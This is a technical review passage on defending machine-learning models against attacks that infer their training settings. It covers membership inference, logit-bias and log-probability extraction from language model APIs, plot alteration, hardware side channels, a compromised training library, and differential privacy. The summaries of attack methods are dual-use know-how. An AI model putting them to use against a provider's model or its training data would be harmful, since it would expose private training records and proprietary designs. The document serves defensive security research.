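Returning a ranking of the classes instead of their probabilities is a poor compromise because the ranking preserves most of what the metamodel uses. Rounding the probabilities would have to be coarse enough to hide this order. If a network returns 0.951 for the digit 4, 0.030 for 9 and 0.012 for 7, rounding to two decimals keeps the order, while rounding to one decimal leaves 1.0 for 4 and zero for the others, which gives the user little more than a label.

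If a service defends itself by adding new noise to every answer, an attacker can repeat a query 100 times and average the answers, which reduces the noise to a tenth. The service can prevent this by always giving the same noisy answer to the same input, but an attacker could send slightly different copies of the input. KL-LiRA, the membership inference attack that chooses shadow-model settings by matching the target's scores, compares only the mean and variance of many scores. An attacker who knew the kind of noise could add it to the shadow models' scores before matching them. Noise also makes the probabilities less reliable for honest users and can change the predicted label when two classes have similar probabilities.

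Withholding scores blocks KL-LiRA in its published form, but it does not rule out membership inference. Pradhan and colleagues describe a separate class of attacks that use only predicted labels.

A service can also look for suspicious queries. This should work best against crafted images and against attacks that send millions of queries with unusual options. It is a weak defence against a metamodel that needs only 100 ordinary images. False alarms are also a problem. If a service has a million customers, ten of whom are attackers, and its detector flags 99 per cent of attackers and 0.1 per cent of honest customers, it will flag about 1,000 honest customers along with the ten attackers. An attacker who splits the queries across several accounts is even harder to detect, and query monitoring cannot detect someone who works from a published plot, because they send no queries.

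Restrictions on language model APIs have had a clearer effect. Since the 2024 attacks on OpenAI's models, most providers have stopped accepting a logit bias and return only the chosen token's log-probability. Under these restrictions, Ellis and colleagues' attack would cost hundreds of times as much as the earlier one and would give only a rough estimate of the model's width.

These restrictions remove features that honest customers use. A customer could use a logit bias to keep a model from using a certain word, or to limit its answer to "yes" or "no". With log-probabilities for both words, they could also see whether the model gave "yes" a probability of 55 or 95 per cent. A provider could keep both features by reporting log-probabilities calculated before the bias is applied, so that a bias would no longer bring unlikely tokens into the returned list. The slower method of raising a token's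 bias until the model picks it would still work.

A service that returns only text may still leak training settings. According to *(A)iSpy*, Paul and Hei used shadow models to infer the model family, size, learning rate and batch size of fine-tuned language models from their generated text. *(A)iSpy* describes earlier attacks of this kind as approximate, indirect or limited to small models. Still, these attacks suggest that hiding probabilities is not enough to protect a fine-tuned model if an attacker has the resources to imitate it.

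### Altering published plots

Zhang and colleagues tested ways of altering a t-SNE plot to hide the network's architecture. The owner can change the embeddings before running t-SNE or move the dots afterwards. To check whether the plot stayed useful, the researchers predicted each dot's class from its nearest neighbours and looked for visible distortions.

Rounding the embeddings to whole numbers only lowered the attack's accuracy on SVHN networks from 74.1 to 69.4 per cent. Rounding the dots' positions to even numbers lowered it to 41.0 per cent but left a visible grid. Two methods worked better. One keeps the largest 60 per cent of the values in each embedding and sets the rest to zero. The other shifts each dot at random, with a standard deviation of 5 per cent of the plot's spread. Neither changed the nearest-neighbour accuracy by more than one percentage point.

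For loss plots, the best method was to replace each value with the average of itself and the next two. With losses of 2.0, 1.4 and 1.1, the first point becomes 1.5. This flattens the steep early part of the curve but preserves its general shape.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the attacker's classifier on altered plots as well as ordinary ones. The table shows how often it identified the architecture correctly. Random guessing would be correct 16.7 per cent of the time.

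| Plot | Alteration | Original attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-SNE | None | 74.1% | 72.5% |
| t-SNE | Largest 60% of values kept | 36.5% | 83.4% |
| t-SNE | Dots shifted at random | 41.1% | 66.7% |
| Loss, with axes | None | 86.8% | 89.5% |
| Loss, with axes | Averaged | 44.5% | 84.1% |
| Loss, without axes | None | 76.2% | 77.5% |
| Loss, without axes | Averaged | 57.1% | 59.2% |

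The adapted attack recovered most of its accuracy in every case except the last. Removing the smaller embedding values even made the architecture easier to identify than in an unaltered plot. This may be because some networks already have many zeros in their embeddings. The defence would leave their plots unchanged while altering others, which would give the classifier another way to tell architectures apart.

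Averaging a loss curve and removing its axes kept the adapted attack's accuracy below 60 per cent, the best lasting result in these tests, but readers can then no longer see the loss values or the length of training. Using an unusual perplexity also helps against attacks on t-SNE plots. A classifier trained on plots with perplexities of 15 and 30 was right only 30.4 per cent of the time on plots with a perplexity of 5, though an attacker could add such plots to the training set.

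All these defences work best if the attacker does not know about them, which conflicts with honest reporting. Readers of a scientific paper need to know that the author smoothed a curve or moved the dots, but an attacker can read the same caption. The tests covered only how well the defences hide the architecture, so they do not show whether the defences would also hide the optimiser or batch size.

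Even a defence that stopped attackers from inferring anything from plots might hinder them little. Zhang and colleagues used the architecture, optimiser and batch size inferred from t-SNE plots to choose a substitute model for building adversarial examples. At the smallest of three alteration sizes, the target misclassified 54.1 per cent of the images, compared with 50.6 per cent when the substitute was chosen at random and 61.6 per cent when the attacker had the target's own weights. The gain over a random substitute was 3 to 3.5 percentage points at all three sizes, smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The experiment did not test the three settings separately, so the architecture may account for the whole gain.

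### Hiding the architecture from the hardware

An owner can reduce side-channel leaks by making different architectures look alike while they run. The simplest way is to pad each layer with units that have no effect on the answer. In the digit network, padding the hidden layer from 100 to 128 units takes 28 per cent more multiplications and hides which width between, say, 65 and 128 the owner chose. Hiding any width up to 1,000 would take ten times the original number of multiplications. Hiding more takes more computation, so most owners could manage only partial concealment.

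Random delays and extra memory traffic add less overhead, but an attacker who can repeat the measurement can average them out. They may not hide much even in a single measurement, since Hu and colleagues' method remained fairly accurate when they added noise. Extra operations that are the same in every run do not average out, but an attacker with the same software could still learn to recognise them, as the adapted plot attack learned to recognise altered plots.

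Trusted hardware keeps a program's memory encrypted and closed to other software on the machine. This protects the weights from an intruder and would defeat attacks that read data in transit between the processor and the GPU. Timing and memory traffic remain exposed, so trusted hardware does not by itself hide the architecture. Running each customer's model on a separate machine blocks attacks through a shared cache, but it leaves some machines partly idle and does not protect a camera or phone that the attacker owns.

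The choice of software can matter as much as a purpose-built defence. Running ResNet-50 on Intel's MKL instead of OpenBLAS defeated the cache attack that doesn't need shared memory. The benefit was much smaller for VGG-16, and an attacker who learned to track MKL's procedure for small matrices could remove much of it.

### Checking the training software

A compromised training library reads the settings directly, so altering the outputs or hiding the architecture from the hardware would not stop it. In *(A)iSpy*, five malware scanners, one of them with 3.6 million signatures, failed to flag the malicious library. According to the paper, public scanning rules do not cover this kind of software, so the test shows a gap in the rules and not necessarily in the scanners. A detector that used summaries of the network's activity and timing scored 0.492, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

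Inspecting the finished model was no more successful, because in the example given, the compromised model had the same number of operations and the same file size as a clean one. Neither further training on clean data nor removing up to half of the weights erased the settings hidden in them. Clearing the last binary digit of every weight also failed, because the library spreads each piece of information over 1,024 weights. Rounding the weights to one or two decimals would change them much more and might work, but the owner would have to check how this affected the model.

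The version that leaks through the model's answers was less durable. It survived five epochs of clean training but began to degrade at ten. The owner would have to do this training with software the attacker does not control, since a compromised library could hide the settings again.

*(A)iSpy* recommends checking where packages come from, building them reproducibly from source, verifying which software is running, and disabling extension interfaces that the owner doesn't use. These measures cost little compared with a large training run and reduce the chance of installing a malicious library, but they don't restrict what an approved library does once it runs. A valid signature doesn't protect the owner if the attacker has compromised the developer who signs the package.

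The paper also proposes limiting which data each extension can access and repeating a sample of training steps on an independent system, but does not test either. Repeating 1 per cent of the steps would add about 1 per cent to the computation, and the owner would have to maintain a second system. If the library altered the weights in only one step, a random 1 per cent sample would miss it 99 times out of 100, so the owner should always include the final steps. The comparison must also tolerate small numerical differences between legitimate systems, and an attacker might keep the changes within that tolerance.

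### Defending against the later attack

An owner can accept that the settings may leak and defend against the attack that uses them. For evasion, this means making the model harder to fool. Wang and Gong describe two such defences. Distillation trains a network on another network's probabilities, but Carlini and Wagner later broke it with new attacks. Region-based classification samples points around an input and takes a majority vote of their labels. Wang and Gong say it forces an attacker to make much larger alterations and does not reduce accuracy on normal inputs. However, a vote over 100 points takes 100 predictions. Gong also helped design the method, so independent tests against attacks built to change the vote would be more convincing.

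The strongest defence against membership inference is training with differential privacy (DP). Pradhan and colleagues tested it at ε = 8 and ε = 1 on pretrained image models adapted to small datasets. The attackers also trained their shadow models with DP to account for the defence. At ε = 8, DP greatly weakened KL-LiRA and ACC-LiRA, which chooses shadow-model settings for accuracy, and also weakened LiRA with the target's real settings. At ε = 1, the attacks did little better than random guessing.

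Knowing the settings still helped the attacker somewhat at ε = 8. LiRA with the real settings was the strongest attack, followed by KL-LiRA. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, KL-LiRA found 1.4 times as many members as ACC-LiRA on average, compared with about four times as many without DP. Keeping the settings secret may therefore add a little protection to a model trained with DP, but DP leaves much less leakage to prevent.

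At ε = 8, the formal limit is so loose that it would allow an almost perfect attack, so the only evidence of protection is that the attacks researchers have tried have failed. At ε = 1, the limit is strict enough to matter, and it holds against any attacker, including one who knows every hyperparameter and adapts to the defence. The limit applies only if the owner implements differential privacy correctly and counts the whole hyperparameter search towards ε.

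DP makes models less accurate because it limits each record's influence and adds noise to every training step. Suppose the owner limits each record's gradient to a length of 1, adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each entry of the sum, and averages over a batch of 100 records. Each entry of the average has noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Across the digit network's 79,510 parameters, the noise has a typical length of 0.01 × √79,510, or 2.8, while the average gradient has a length of at most 1. If the owner trained only the last layer's 1,010 parameters, the noise would have a length of about 0.3. Larger batches reduce the noise further, and some of it averages out over many steps.

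Differential privacy (DP) is more practical for adapting a pretrained model than for training one from scratch. According to Pradhan and colleagues, training from scratch with DP leaves a significant accuracy gap even on simple image benchmarks, and they consider such models unsuitable for real-world use. The best results come from pretraining on public data and applying DP only when training on the sensitive data. An owner without a suitable public model therefore loses much more accuracy.

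Keeping the settings secret does not reduce accuracy, but for a model trained without DP it gives training-set members little protection from an attacker with enough compute to search for a good match. It gives no protection if the settings leak. In these experiments, LiRA would have done little better than guessing against a model trained with DP at ε = 1, even if the owner had published the learning rate and batch size.
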